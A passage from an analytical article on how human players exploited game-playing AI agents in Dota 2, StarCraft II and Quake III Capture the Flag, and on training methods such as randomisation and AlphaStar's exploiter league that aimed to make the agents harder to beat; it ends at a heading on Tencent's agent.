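The third method took much more skill. Shadow Fiend's main spell, raze, damages a patch of ground at a fixed distance in front of the hero, so the player has to face the target from the right distance. Several players killed the bot at level one by landing three to five razes in quick succession. They were rated 6,000 to 7,000, and 99.99% of Dota 2 players are rated below 7,500.

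These methods show different kinds of weakness. Creep pulling is an exploit in the narrow sense, since a competent human would probably notice the missing creeps and respond. The two-item opening is closer to cheese because it relies on a very early kill. The raze kills needed no trick, as the players won a fight in which both sides had the same hero and spells. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 1,000 games the players won, so the event shows that the bot had weaknesses but not how often players used them.

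OpenAI thought it could fix each weakness in the one-on-one game as it had fixed the wand problem. It didn't expect this approach to work in five-on-five matches, where an agent would have to handle strange situations that nobody had listed.

### Randomised training games

As a more general remedy, OpenAI made training games more varied. Its first agent, in March 2017, beat hand-written bots but played badly against humans. The team then randomised properties of the units in training, such as their health, speed and starting level, and the agent began to beat humans. Later, when one test player kept beating the one-on-one bot, the team increased the randomisation, and according to OpenAI the player started to lose.

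In ordinary self-play, two copies of an agent usually reach a fight in similar condition, so the agent gets little practice at uneven fights. If its opponent sometimes starts with extra speed or health, the agent has to learn what to do when it can't run away or win by trading blows. OpenAI's evidence that this helped is only a before-and-after comparison. The bot was also improving for other reasons, which may account for some of the change.

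Randomising units is also limited because it changes the situation but not how the opponent, which is still a copy of the agent, chooses its actions. A copy with extra health has no particular reason to lead creeps around the map, so the agent is unlikely to learn how to respond when a human does. OpenAI had already introduced random speeds before the 2017 event, yet players still won by buying items that made them faster.

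For OpenAI Five, the team kept these randomisations and added others. Berner and colleagues describe adding, removing and swapping items in the heroes' usual builds, a broader version of the fix for Pajkatt's wand. The agent encountered many unusual items in training before any human used them against it. But random purchases are mostly worse than planned ones, so a strong but unusual build would still have been rare in training.

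OpenAI also randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Early agents couldn't kill Roshan and learned to stay away, which would have kept them from discovering when they had become strong enough to kill it. Because Roshan sometimes had very little health, agents could kill it early in training and learn that it was worth attacking. Of the measures it lists, OpenAI reports switching off only the random lane assignments to test their effect.

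### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI (2019) presented its second public challenge, OpenAI Five Arena, as a test of how well clever strategies would work against the new agent, after such strategies had beaten the one-on-one bot. Anyone could register for Arena, which opened on the evening of 18 April, five days after the OG match, and closed just before midnight on 21 April.

The agent did not learn during those 78 hours. OpenAI's team explained in a question-and-answer session, archived by gwern, that it had exported a frozen copy of the network a few days earlier. Every team played the same opponent, so a plan that worked once could work again. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that teams repeated whatever had worked for them.

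The bots didn't adapt to their opponents, which gave humans an advantage. But the 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, an average of 2.3 each, so a typical team played too few games to try many ideas.

OpenAI Five's win rate depends on how one counts games that the human team abandoned. Berner and colleagues counted all 3,140 of them as wins for the agent.

| Games counted | Games | Losses | Agent's win rate |
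| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All games | 7,257 | 42 | 99.4% |
| Without abandoned games | 4,117 | 42 | 99.0% |
| Without abandoned games or the ten-win team's wins | 4,107 | 32 | 99.2% |

Both of the first two figures are slightly inaccurate. Leaving out every abandoned game excludes some real wins, because teams often quit when they were losing. Counting them all includes games that teams quit straight after choosing heroes, which are little evidence of how well the agent played. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixed the two counts, giving 4,075 wins, which excludes abandoned games, alongside 99.4%, which includes them.

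Humans needed 459 games and just over six hours to get their first win. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in 45 minutes and led by 34 kills to 24, according to ONE Esports. Only three teams won in the first 1,000 games, and another 26 won in the remaining 6,257, or about four per 1,000. A slight increase is what one would expect if players were learning, but this one is small enough to be chance.

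The players who beat the agent were very good. GamesBeat reported that there were 115, with an average rating of 6,500, and that 63% held Immortal, the game's highest rank. Creep pulling in 2017, by contrast, seems to require more patience than skill.

The losses were also very unevenly spread. Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, and one of them won ten games, or 24% of the agent's losses. The other 28 teams won 32 games between them. Since each won at least one, at least 24 of them won exactly once.

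### How one team won ten games

ONE Esports reported that the team with ten wins relied on split-pushing, or attacking in several places at once so that a grouped enemy cannot defend them all. The players spread out over the three lanes and avoided team fights. They also cut creeps, which means they killed the agent's creep waves before the waves could reach the human side's buildings. This helped defend the buildings because a rule called backdoor protection makes most of them much harder to damage when no attacking creeps are nearby.

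Suppose, to use an invented number, that an undefended tower falls after one minute of attack. If all five bots attack in one lane while single human players attack in the other two, the humans take two towers and the bots take one. If the bots all go back to defend one tower, they still lose the other. If a human has also killed the creeps in front of the bots, the bots' attack does little damage, and they may lose two towers without taking any.

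The grouped team's main advantage is its strength in fights, which doesn't help if its opponents refuse to fight. Its best response is to send one or two heroes to each threatened lane. OpenAI Five could split up, as it showed against OG, but each small group then lost the support that made the team strong. The ten-win team made small groups even less useful by turning its heroes invisible so they could hit a building and escape. Its players also bought items that did extra damage to buildings, and once they had exposed the ancient, they could destroy it before OpenAI Five returned to defend it.

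PC Gamer had already noticed this weakness at the August 2018 Benchmark, where humans could use invisibility to escape fights with little trouble. It reported that OpenAI knew and was working on the problem, but the tactic still worked eight months later. OpenAI's hand-written rules may be part of the cause, because they decided what the bots bought, and players need special items to reveal invisible heroes. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't remove, but he thought the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility.

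Self-play also helps explain why split-pushing worked. OpenAI Five's training opponents fought as a group too, so it probably had little practice against five opponents who avoided fighting throughout a match. In the session that gwern archived, a player who had watched some of the human wins complained that the bots reacted to what they saw but didn't anticipate. The player said a human team would notice that a hero kept attacking the top lane and would set a trap there.

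One of OpenAI's researchers said in the same session that the agent commits to attacking particular towers 60 to 90 seconds ahead. This is evidence only that it plans its own attacks. Stopping a split-push requires predicting where the opponents will attack next.

The description of the team's method comes from a ONE Esports news summary, not from the players, and leaves unclear whether they used the same plan in all ten games. The plan does resemble the one N0tail described after the OG match.

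### Did Arena show that the agent was hard to exploit?

Brockman told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue every weakness, but that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-written bots. Some players disagreed, claiming that the agent had only one strategy, deathball, and that top players who learned to counter it then won more than half their games.

The totals support Brockman fairly well. In 2017, players found three kinds of winning method in about 1,000 games, including one that avoided the bot altogether. In 2019, they played seven times as many games against OpenAI Five, and almost every winning team won only once. The one plan known to have worked repeatedly, split-pushing, needed five people to coordinate for a whole match. Split-pushing was well known as the standard reply to a deathball. It seems to have been hard to carry out, but the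 totals don't show how many teams tried it and failed.

The ten-win team is the best evidence for the players' claim. Both ONE Esports and WIN.gg describe its wins as a streak. A team with an even chance in each game would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning its next ten. This team had almost certainly become more likely than not to beat the agent, at least with the heroes and tactics it was using.

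The claim is much harder to extend to other teams. A single win can't show that a team would usually beat the agent, and at most four other teams won more than once. GamesBeat also reported that teams with at least one win had a 24% win rate. If that figure pools all their games, they played about 175 in total. If the ten-win team played 20 of those, the others won 32 of 155, or 21%. But these rates include games from before a team had worked out what to do, so a team could have lost eight games while learning and then won its last two.

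The team records may also undercount repeat winners. Twenty-nine teams of five would have 145 places, but GamesBeat counted only 115 winning players. Unless some teams were short of players, some people must have won with more than one team. If a player learned the counter with one team and then taught it to another, the records would show one win for each team.

OpenAI's team rejected the part of the claim about a single strategy. One member said in the archived session that the agent's plans were much more varied than a five-hero push, and that the push was more dangerous when the agent used it because its heroes coordinated so well in fights. Another said that the agent could learn other methods through self-play. Neither reply addresses the claim that a prepared team could usually beat the version that played in Arena.

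Brockman and the players could both be right. An exploit can be hard to carry out and still usually work for the teams that master it. The agent's overall win rate stays high as long as few teams have learned it.

Settling the dispute would require each winning team's results in order, with the names of its players and the games it abandoned. One could then calculate the share of its games that each team won after first adopting the counter. Replays would show which teams split-pushed, and whether those that failed with it had made mistakes or had met an agent that could defend against it. OpenAI's team said during Arena that it planned to release the replay files and an analysis of the results.

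## AlphaStar's unit control, rushes and training league

AlphaStar is a StarCraft II agent built by Google's DeepMind. In December 2018 it won all ten games against two professionals, and in January 2019 it lost a live rematch to one of them. Critics argued that it won the ten games through unit control that no human could match. Players call moment-to-moment unit control micro and the larger plan of economy, timing and territory macro.

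AlphaStar played one against one, so its games can't show how well separate players cooperate. They are still relevant to team games, because a StarCraft player with dozens of units must choose, like a Dota 2 team, between moving as one group and attacking in several places. AlphaStar's training method can also be applied to teams. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) used a version of it to train players for a simulated football game.

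### The ten wins

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced on 24 January that the agent had beaten Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind ranked MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, because AlphaStar could only play Protoss against Protoss. All ten games took place on the same map.

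The professionals met a different agent in every game. DeepMind had trained a large population of agents, worked out which mixture of them was hardest to exploit, and drew the opponents from that mixture. The Escapist's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II* objected that a human who spotted a weakness in one game had no chance to use it in the next.

Mixing strategies is legitimate in a game with hidden information. A mixture of agents may be hard to exploit even if each agent in it would lose to a known trick, just as random play is hard to exploit in rock-paper-scissors. But the ten wins give little evidence of how any one of those agents would have done against a player who had studied it.

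The fights that drew the most comment involved massed Stalkers, Protoss units that shoot from a distance and can teleport a short way. Immortals are their natural counter and should win when both groups are large, but AlphaStar could beat them by pulling each damaged Stalker back just before it died.

A simple model shows how much this is worth. Suppose every unit deals damage at a rate of $k$ units' worth of health per second. Army B has $N$ units and loses them one at a time. Army A has $M$ units and pulls back its wounded so well that all $M$ keep shooting until their combined health runs out. Army B is gone after $N/(kM)$ seconds, and its average size over that time is $N/2$, so the damage it deals is

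$$k \times \frac{N}{2} \times \frac{N}{kM} = \frac{N^2}{2M}.$$

Army A wins if this is less than its total health $M$, so it needs only about 71% as many units as its opponent. Eight units with perfect control beat ten without it, taking 6.25 units' worth of damage and losing none. If neither side pulled back its wounded, the ten would win with about six left. The model exaggerates the effect, since a retreating unit briefly stops shooting, but it shows how control can make up for a weaker army.

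### Averages and bursts

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM). DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in these matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. From this and a later experiment with the in-game camera, DeepMind concluded that the agent had won through better decisions rather than speed.

Average APM is a poor basis for that conclusion because many human actions do nothing. Five days later, DeepMind added in a note that rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

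The replays record every command, so they show when each player was fast. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa also had the higher five-second peak, at 615 APM against AlphaStar's 495. He reached it early on by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which had almost no effect on the game, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game.

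Comparing AlphaStar's games against MaNa with 15 games between professionals gives these typical five-second peaks:

| Player and situation | Peak APM | Commands in five seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals outside combat | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals in combat | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| AlphaStar in combat, lowest peak in a win over MaNa | Almost 500 | About 41 |

No professional clearly passed 450 APM in combat, and one won a game with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds on 14 occasions, and over 500 on six. The comparison involves some judgement, because players also order new units during a fight, and holding down one key can register as many commands. This inflates the human figures, so AlphaStar's advantage was larger than it looks.

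AlphaStar also had a better view of the map. Fog of war hid the same things from it as from a human, but it could see everything else at once, as if zoomed out. A human sees one small part of the map in detail and a miniature of the rest, and has to move the camera to identify a cluster of dots on the miniature. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar shifted its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. The Escapist replied that this resembles moving one's eyes across a very large screen, which human players must do in addition to moving the camera.

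### How MaNa won the rematch

For the live game, DeepMind used a new prototype that had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days. According to The Escapist, it again got ahead through fast, accurate control, gathered a large army, and set out for MaNa's base. MaNa then flew a couple of units into the agent's base and began doing minor damage. The agent could have ignored them and won, but it turned its whole army around. When the army arrived, MaNa flew his units away. Each time the army set out again, he came back and the agent repeated its mistake, until he had built an army big enough to beat it.

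Players call this harassment, and it is a normal tactic. A human would leave a few units at home, build fixed defences, or make one or two flying units to shoot down the intruders. Harassment worked as an exploit here because the agent gave the same bad response every time. Split-pushing teams found a similar weakness in OpenAI Five. Both agents were strongest when their forces stayed together and had trouble when they needed to be in two places at once.

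MaNa could also see nearly everything the agent built because he kept an Observer, an invisible scouting unit, inside its base (Liu, 2021, *Rethinking of AlphaStar*).

It is hard to tell how much the camera contributed to this loss. In DeepMind's internal ratings, the camera version was almost level with the version that saw the whole map. But the prototype had trained for about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, and it may have had more trouble following events in two places because it could no longer watch both at once. The earlier agents may have had the same weakness, but MaNa played each of them only once.

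### Did precise control replace strategy?

The Escapist described a fight from the ten wins in which AlphaStar attacked uphill, through a narrow passage, with fewer and weaker units, and still won. Choosing that fight would have been a serious mistake for a human. If an agent can win such fights, training puts little pressure on it to learn where and when a normal army should attack, and observers can't tell from the result whether it has learned this.

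Defenders answered that AlphaStar was also good at the rest of the game. MaNa was impressed by its advanced moves and said it used different strategies in almost every game. DeepMind described some agents that built more workers than usual to strengthen their economy, and others that sacrificed two Oracles, which are flying raiders, to disrupt the opponent's. Before it could use its unit control in a decisive battle, AlphaStar had to get there at the right time with an army of roughly the right size, while professionals tried to stop it.

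The later AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), reports that some earlier bots performed tens of thousands of actions per minute or saw the whole map at once, yet none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. Speed alone was therefore not enough, and AlphaStar's economy and timing must have been much better than those of earlier bots. But the ten wins don't show whether its economy and timing were good enough to beat MaNa without superhuman bursts of speed.

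Speed and judgement are also hard to separate in StarCraft. To save a wounded Stalker, a player has to notice it, decide that it is worth saving, and choose where to send it. Both professionals and amateurs can click quickly enough, so professionals are faster mostly because they have practised making the decision. On this view, AlphaStar's bursts of rapid actions were a form of skill, but they still make it hard to tell whether it could plan, scout and adapt.

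A fair test has to limit the agent's control during training as well, because slowing down a finished agent wouldn't remove the confounder. An agent that learned with perfect control will have chosen plans that depend on it, so it may perform worse under a limit than one that had the limit from the start.

### AlphaStar on the public ladder

DeepMind did this for the next version, which played on Battle.net, the game's online matchmaking service, in the summer of 2019. These were the main changes:

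| | December 2018 | Final ladder version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View | Whole map | Camera |
| Action limit | Looser | 22 agent actions in five seconds |
| Agents | A new one each game | One for each race |
| Opponents | Two known professionals | Players matched by rating, unaware of whom they faced |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

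The limit of 22 comes to 264 agent actions a minute, or as many as 792 on the game's own counter. According to DeepMind's October post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), one agent action can include selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. Camera movements also count towards the limit, although the game doesn't include them in APM.

AlphaStar's agents averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute (APM) depending on their race, while their opponents averaged between 234 and 317. Liu, who had built a small-scale reproduction of AlphaStar, argued that APM was still the wrong measure and instead used the game's count of effective actions, which leaves out useless repeats. The Protoss agent averaged 182 effective actions a minute, and its opponents averaged 154. Humans also used about half of their actions to move the camera, compared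 with about a third for AlphaStar. Liu estimated from this that AlphaStar had 124 effective actions a minute left for everything else, 58% more than the 78 humans had.

Liu also called the camera "fake". AlphaStar got only limited information about enemy units outside the camera view, but it could still select its own units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged this and said the agent didn't seem to use it. TLO, who advised on the limits and is an author of the paper, found the new version fair. He said AlphaStar no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places, so the camera probably made harassment more effective.

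Under these conditions AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players. Its ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues put the chance that a player rated $r$ beats one rated $r_i$ at about $\Phi((r-r_i)/568)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimated TLO's rating at 6,334, so by this formula he would win 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. At these ratings, AlphaStar was a strong professional-level player but would no longer be expected to win ten games out of ten.

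Opponents on the ladder had very little chance to prepare for AlphaStar. They had agreed that they might be matched against it, but it played under anonymous accounts. After 50 games with an earlier version, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games, and DeepMind began switching accounts. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

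In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019), Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft system so far but thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. He said the game was "nowhere near being 'solved'", although DeepMind considered its StarCraft II challenge complete.

### What the ladder replays show

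Liu studied the 90 games of the final version and found several that support Churchill's view. In one, a human beat the Protoss agent with a cannon rush. The agent had learned to stop the usual form of this attack by sending workers to destroy the cannon before it was finished, but this player put the cannon in a narrow space between two pylons, the buildings that power it. The agent split its workers between the cannon and both pylons, and the cannon survived.

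In another game, the agent's army ran into Lurkers, Zerg units that attack while invisible. It advanced and retreated for several minutes without building a detector to reveal them, although it already had what it needed to make one. The Terran agent once spent about five minutes trying to place buildings on a Zerg growth, where Terran can't build. These mistakes suggest that the agent had learned responses to common situations without learning the rules behind them.

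AlphaStar's Protoss agent scouted more often than the other two, though not in every game. The Terran agent usually scouted only against another Terran player. The Zerg agent scouted with slow flying units instead of workers, and it lost to some early rushes because it discovered them too late.

The agents also varied their strategies little. Liu reports that the Protoss agent always opened with a second base, then harassed with light ground units called Adepts, and then with Oracles. The Zerg agent followed one plan in 93% of its games. Liu took this as evidence of narrow strategy, but the agents had little reason to vary their openings in anonymous games, where opponents don't know whom they are facing and can't prepare. Training didn't require variety either, because against any fixed mixture of opponents, some single strategy does at least as well as any mixture of strategies. An agent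 that learns a best response can therefore settle on one plan.

These games show particular weaknesses, but not how reliably a human could exploit them. The player who used the unusual cannon rush won one game, and AlphaStar won about two thirds of its games overall. Twenty more games between that player and the same agent would have given a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

### How the training league works

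AlphaStar's developers designed a training league to keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Before the league started, each agent learned to imitate humans from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This alone put the agents above 84% of ranked players. It also gave them a range of human openings, which they would have been very unlikely to find by trying random actions.

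Each agent then improves by reinforcement learning. The main reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers. Training penalizes the agent for moving too far from the imitated policy, and in some games it also rewards a main agent for following an opening taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human data critical in their experiments.

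The league has twelve learning agents. From time to time it saves a frozen copy of one of them as a new player, and by the end of 44 days it had created almost 900. The agents are of three types, which differ mainly in whom they play:

| Type | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Does it restart from the imitated policy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents (3) | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% main players they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
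| Main exploiters (3) | Current main agents, or their earlier copies if the exploiter wins too rarely to learn | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
| League exploiters (6) | All saved players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | One time in four |

Main agents train to beat every opponent, while a main exploiter trains only to find a weakness in the current main agents and may use a plan that would lose to almost any other opponent. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that the whole league hasn't learned to beat. Once a copy of an exploiter joins the league, the main agents keep playing against it until they can beat it. Exploiters can introduce new strategies, unlike the past versions of itself that OpenAI Five trained against.

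Choosing saved opponents at random would waste most of the games, because a main agent beats most old players nearly every time. With hundreds of harmless players in the pool, the agent could also rarely face an exploiter that had found a serious weakness in it. The league therefore weights each saved player by how hard it is to beat. If $x$ is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the usual weight is $(1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league instead uses $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of similar strength.

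With $p=2$ and just three saved opponents, the agent's games would be divided like this:

| Agent's chance of winning | Random choice | Weight $(1-x)^2$ | Weight $x(1-x)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 70% | 33% | 12% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 87% | 38% |

An agent that wins 95%, 70% and 20% of its games against three opponents has an average win rate of 62%. It could raise that average by improving against the middle opponent and ignoring the one that usually beats it. The weight $(1-x)^2$ makes this much less rewarding, because the agent then plays most of its games against the opponent that usually beats it.

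### What happened to early rushes

In the league that produced the December agents, early agents favoured rushes with Photon Cannons or with invisible fighters called Dark Templars. DeepMind reported that agents discarded these "cheesy" strategies as training progressed and moved towards stronger economies and more elaborate harassment. That league used an earlier design, in which agents had individual goals such as beating one particular competitor or building more of a particular unit.

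This should happen to cheese as opponents learn to defend against it. DeepMind's account is good evidence that the December agents didn't depend on a rush that their own league could stop. It is weaker evidence about rushes that no league agent had tried, and the cannon rush on the ladder was a small change to a familiar plan.

Vinyals and colleagues tested robustness more directly with the later league. They trained 17 agents to follow particular strategies, including a cannon rush and early flying units, and kept them out of the main agents' training. As training went on, the main agents did better against these 17 agents, and the main exploiters won less often. Both results suggest that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit, although the exploiters could have won less partly because they had to start again after each attempt.

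The league's results show that exploiters played differently from main agents. The researchers counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three agents beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone, where newer agents almost always beat older ones.

In a smaller experiment with one map and only Protoss, a league of only main agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540 against a fixed set of test agents. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Exploiters therefore made the main agents stronger in general, as well as fixing individual weaknesses. However, the test agents included 20 league exploiters from a full training run, so practice against exploiters may have helped especially on this test.

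Agents trained with plain self-play also got high ratings in these experiments, but they were more likely to forget how to beat their past versions, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

The researchers also varied the APM limit during training. Lowering it far enough made the agent much weaker, as expected, but raising it also made the agent weaker. They suggested that an agent with more actions may refine its micro instead of learning different strategies. This fits the critics' concern about the January version and suggests that an action limit can improve an agent's strategy as well as make the contest fairer.

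### Later StarCraft II agents

Other teams found the league hard to copy because it needed so much computing power. DeepMind gave each of its twelve agents 32 specialised processors for 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source project with much less computing power, found that a single training period for its exploiters would take more than ten days at AlphaStar's settings. Its developers designed a different kind of exploiter that keeps supplying the main agent with opponents of comparable strength.

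Another successor, SCC, beat professionals in June 2020. Liu put its average speed at 250 to 400 APM and inferred from videos that it didn't use a camera. If so, its wins raise the same doubts as AlphaStar's first ten.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) presents ROA-Star, which addresses two of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Its exploiters pursue assigned goals, which makes them better at finding weaknesses than exploiters that choose their own plan. Its agents also learn to model the opponent's strategy during the game and respond to it, which gives them more reason to scout and should help them recognise a rush sooner. The developers claim to have trained a superhuman agent with orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar needed. They compared it with AlphaStar only in Protoss against Protoss games, so the comparison leaves out the rushes that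 beat AlphaStar's Zerg agent.

More recent work uses large language models. *Adaptive Command* (2025) uses one to adjust a StarCraft II policy during the game, and *JEV-Star* (2026) combines language-model planning with fast control. *Compiled Agency* (2026) has coding agents act as game-AI researchers, in games that include StarCraft II and Civilization. When a language model plans and a faster system controls the units, a win could come from either part. Replacing the language model with a fixed plan while keeping the same controller would show how much the language model's planning contributes.

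Tests of language models on StarCraft II differ in how much of the game they include. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) introduced a benchmark with full games, all three races, detailed unit commands and matches between agents. The three earlier benchmarks the paper lists had no matches between agents, so they couldn't show whether one agent would learn to exploit another.

*Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering several video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model generates its next action. This removes the advantage of speed, but also the need to decide under time pressure. In matches between models, *Orak* compares the sizes of the two armies at the end instead of recording who won, though the player with the larger army can still lose. In one of AlphaStar's ladder games, both sides attacked each other's bases, and AlphaStar had a population of 135 against its human opponent's 38. AlphaStar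 lost because the human hid some buildings and destroyed AlphaStar's buildings faster.

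## Broader tests of team agents in Capture the Flag and Honor of Kings

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents and Tencent's Honor of Kings agents beat strong human players under more varied conditions than OpenAI Five or AlphaStar faced. DeepMind changed the map in every game, and Tencent let players choose from 40 heroes. Two professional games testers learned to beat DeepMind's agents consistently, but only when the map stayed the same.

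### Training on maps that change every game

Capture the Flag is a mode of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. Two teams start at opposite ends of a map, each with a flag in its base. A player scores by taking the enemy's flag and carrying it to their own flag, which must be in its base. Players can tag opponents with a laser-like gadget. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at their own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

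In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents that each control one player in a team of two. Each agent sees only its own player's screen, as an 84-by-84-pixel image, and cannot send messages to its teammate.

A program generates the maps. The indoor maps are mazes of rooms and corridors, and almost every game has a new one, so an agent has to learn how to explore rather than memorise the way to the flag. The outdoor maps come from a set of 1,000 hilly landscapes, ten of which the researchers kept for testing.

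The researchers trained 30 agents at the same time. For each game, the system picked one agent at random, added three others of similar strength, and split the four into two teams at random. Each agent therefore played with and against many others. In the plain self-play version used for comparison, all four players were copies of the same agent.

Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, so each agent in the population has its own set of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged. From time to time, the system compares two agents. If one is clearly weaker, the weaker one copies the other's network, rewards and training settings, and the system randomly changes some of these values by 20%. Rewards that help a team win spread through the population this way, whereas OpenAI chose its Dota 2 rewards by hand.

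The agents continued to change strategy after finding one that worked. Halfway through training they often followed their teammates around, but later they mostly stopped and spent more time defending their base. However, when weaker agents copy stronger ones, the population becomes more alike, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping it diverse as a limitation. Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, none of the 30 agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others.

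### A tournament with mixed teams

The main human test was a tournament with 40 people who had played first-person games before. Each played two practice games against scripted bots and then seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, who could be humans, fully trained agents or a simpler version of the agents. Players didn't know which of these they were playing with or against, and they weren't allowed to talk. The maps were new to everyone.

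On average, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. No pair of humans beat a pair of the full agents, and a human with an agent as a teammate had about a 5% chance of beating them. In *Capture the Flag* (2019), an update on DeepMind's website, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues report that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the humans.

The tournament rules out memorised routes as the explanation for the agents' wins. Practice with particular partners is also an unlikely explanation, because the agents did well with human teammates they had never played with. The tournament is much weaker evidence of how the agents would do against prepared opponents. The humans had played at most eight games before their last one, and they couldn't talk to their teammates, which made it hard to agree on a plan.

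### Slower reactions and worse aim

The agents might still have won the tournament by aiming better, since they were faster and more accurate than humans at short range:

| Measure | Agents | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time from first seeing an opponent to trying to tag them | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Share of tag attempts that succeed | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

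To see how much tagging accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues made the game ignore some of the agents' tags in games against medium-strength scripted bots. The agents won practically every game at their normal accuracy and still won about 90% at 40% accuracy, which is below the human level. At human accuracy, they beat the bots more often than humans did, but their average lead in flags was about the same. Accuracy therefore seems to explain much of the agents' lead in flags, but less of how often they won.

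Ignoring tags also made the agents slower to tag an opponent successfully. Their win rate did not change at averages up to 375 milliseconds, but it fell to 85% at 448 milliseconds. Ignoring tags only roughly imitates slow reactions, because a slow human is also late to notice a flag or a doorway. The agents also hadn't trained under these limits.

A later experiment fixed both problems by training new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. If that delay adds to the 258 milliseconds in the table, these agents needed about 525 milliseconds to respond to an opponent, close to the human figure. They tagged opponents about as often as humans did but captured more flags. Jaderberg and colleagues report that strong human players won 21% of their games against the delayed agents and intermediate players won 12%.

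This is good evidence that fast reactions were not the main reason the agents won. It is weaker evidence against accuracy being the main reason, since a delayed agent may still succeed in more of the tags it attempts.

In another experiment, two copies of an agent had five minutes to carry home as many flags as they could on unfamiliar maps with no opponents, so aim didn't matter. The full agents averaged 37 flags, compared with 14 for the scripted bots and 9 for an agent trained by self-play with Quake's standard points as rewards. Agents trained only for this task managed 44. The full agents were evidently good at finding their way and sharing the work, though the experiment didn't measure how much their aim contributed in real matches.

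### Professional testers look for a weakness

Jaderberg and colleagues also asked two professional games testers to find a strategy that would beat the agents. The testers could talk freely and always faced the same two agents, which did not change during the test.

The testers began on a single complex map that the agents had never trained on. After six hours, they could win consistently. They had played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, mapped those routes, and coordinated their own flag runs to avoid them.

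When every game had a new map, the testers found no plan that won consistently. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of their games and drew 6.3%. IEEE Spectrum gives the same practice time and win rate in its account of the published paper, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), and notes that the testers' success on the fixed map was reported only in a supplement.

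Counting a draw as half a win, the testers scored 28% on changing maps. This gives no useful lower bound on the agents' exploitability, because it is below 50%. They still did much better than the human pairs in the tournament, who never won. The testers may have done better because they practised, could talk, or were better players to begin with.

The agents probably had preferred routes on the changing maps too, but opponents can only exploit them if they know where the routes go, and five minutes on a new map is very little time to find out. Changing the map in every game therefore prevents humans from studying the agents, as well as preventing the agents from relying on memorised routes. A developer who tests only on changing maps could miss that an agent is predictable.

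IEEE Spectrum concluded that people can still beat software in a well-studied battle, but that such battles are rare in real life. Players of competitive games fight them routinely, because they practise on the same maps for months. A human team that kept losing would presumably change its routes, so the agents' defeats on fixed maps show a real gap in their skill.

The testers also played against the delayed agents and won 30% of the time. Without knowing how many games they played, we cannot tell whether the delay made the agents easier to beat or the testers were slightly luckier.

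### Tencent's 40-hero agent

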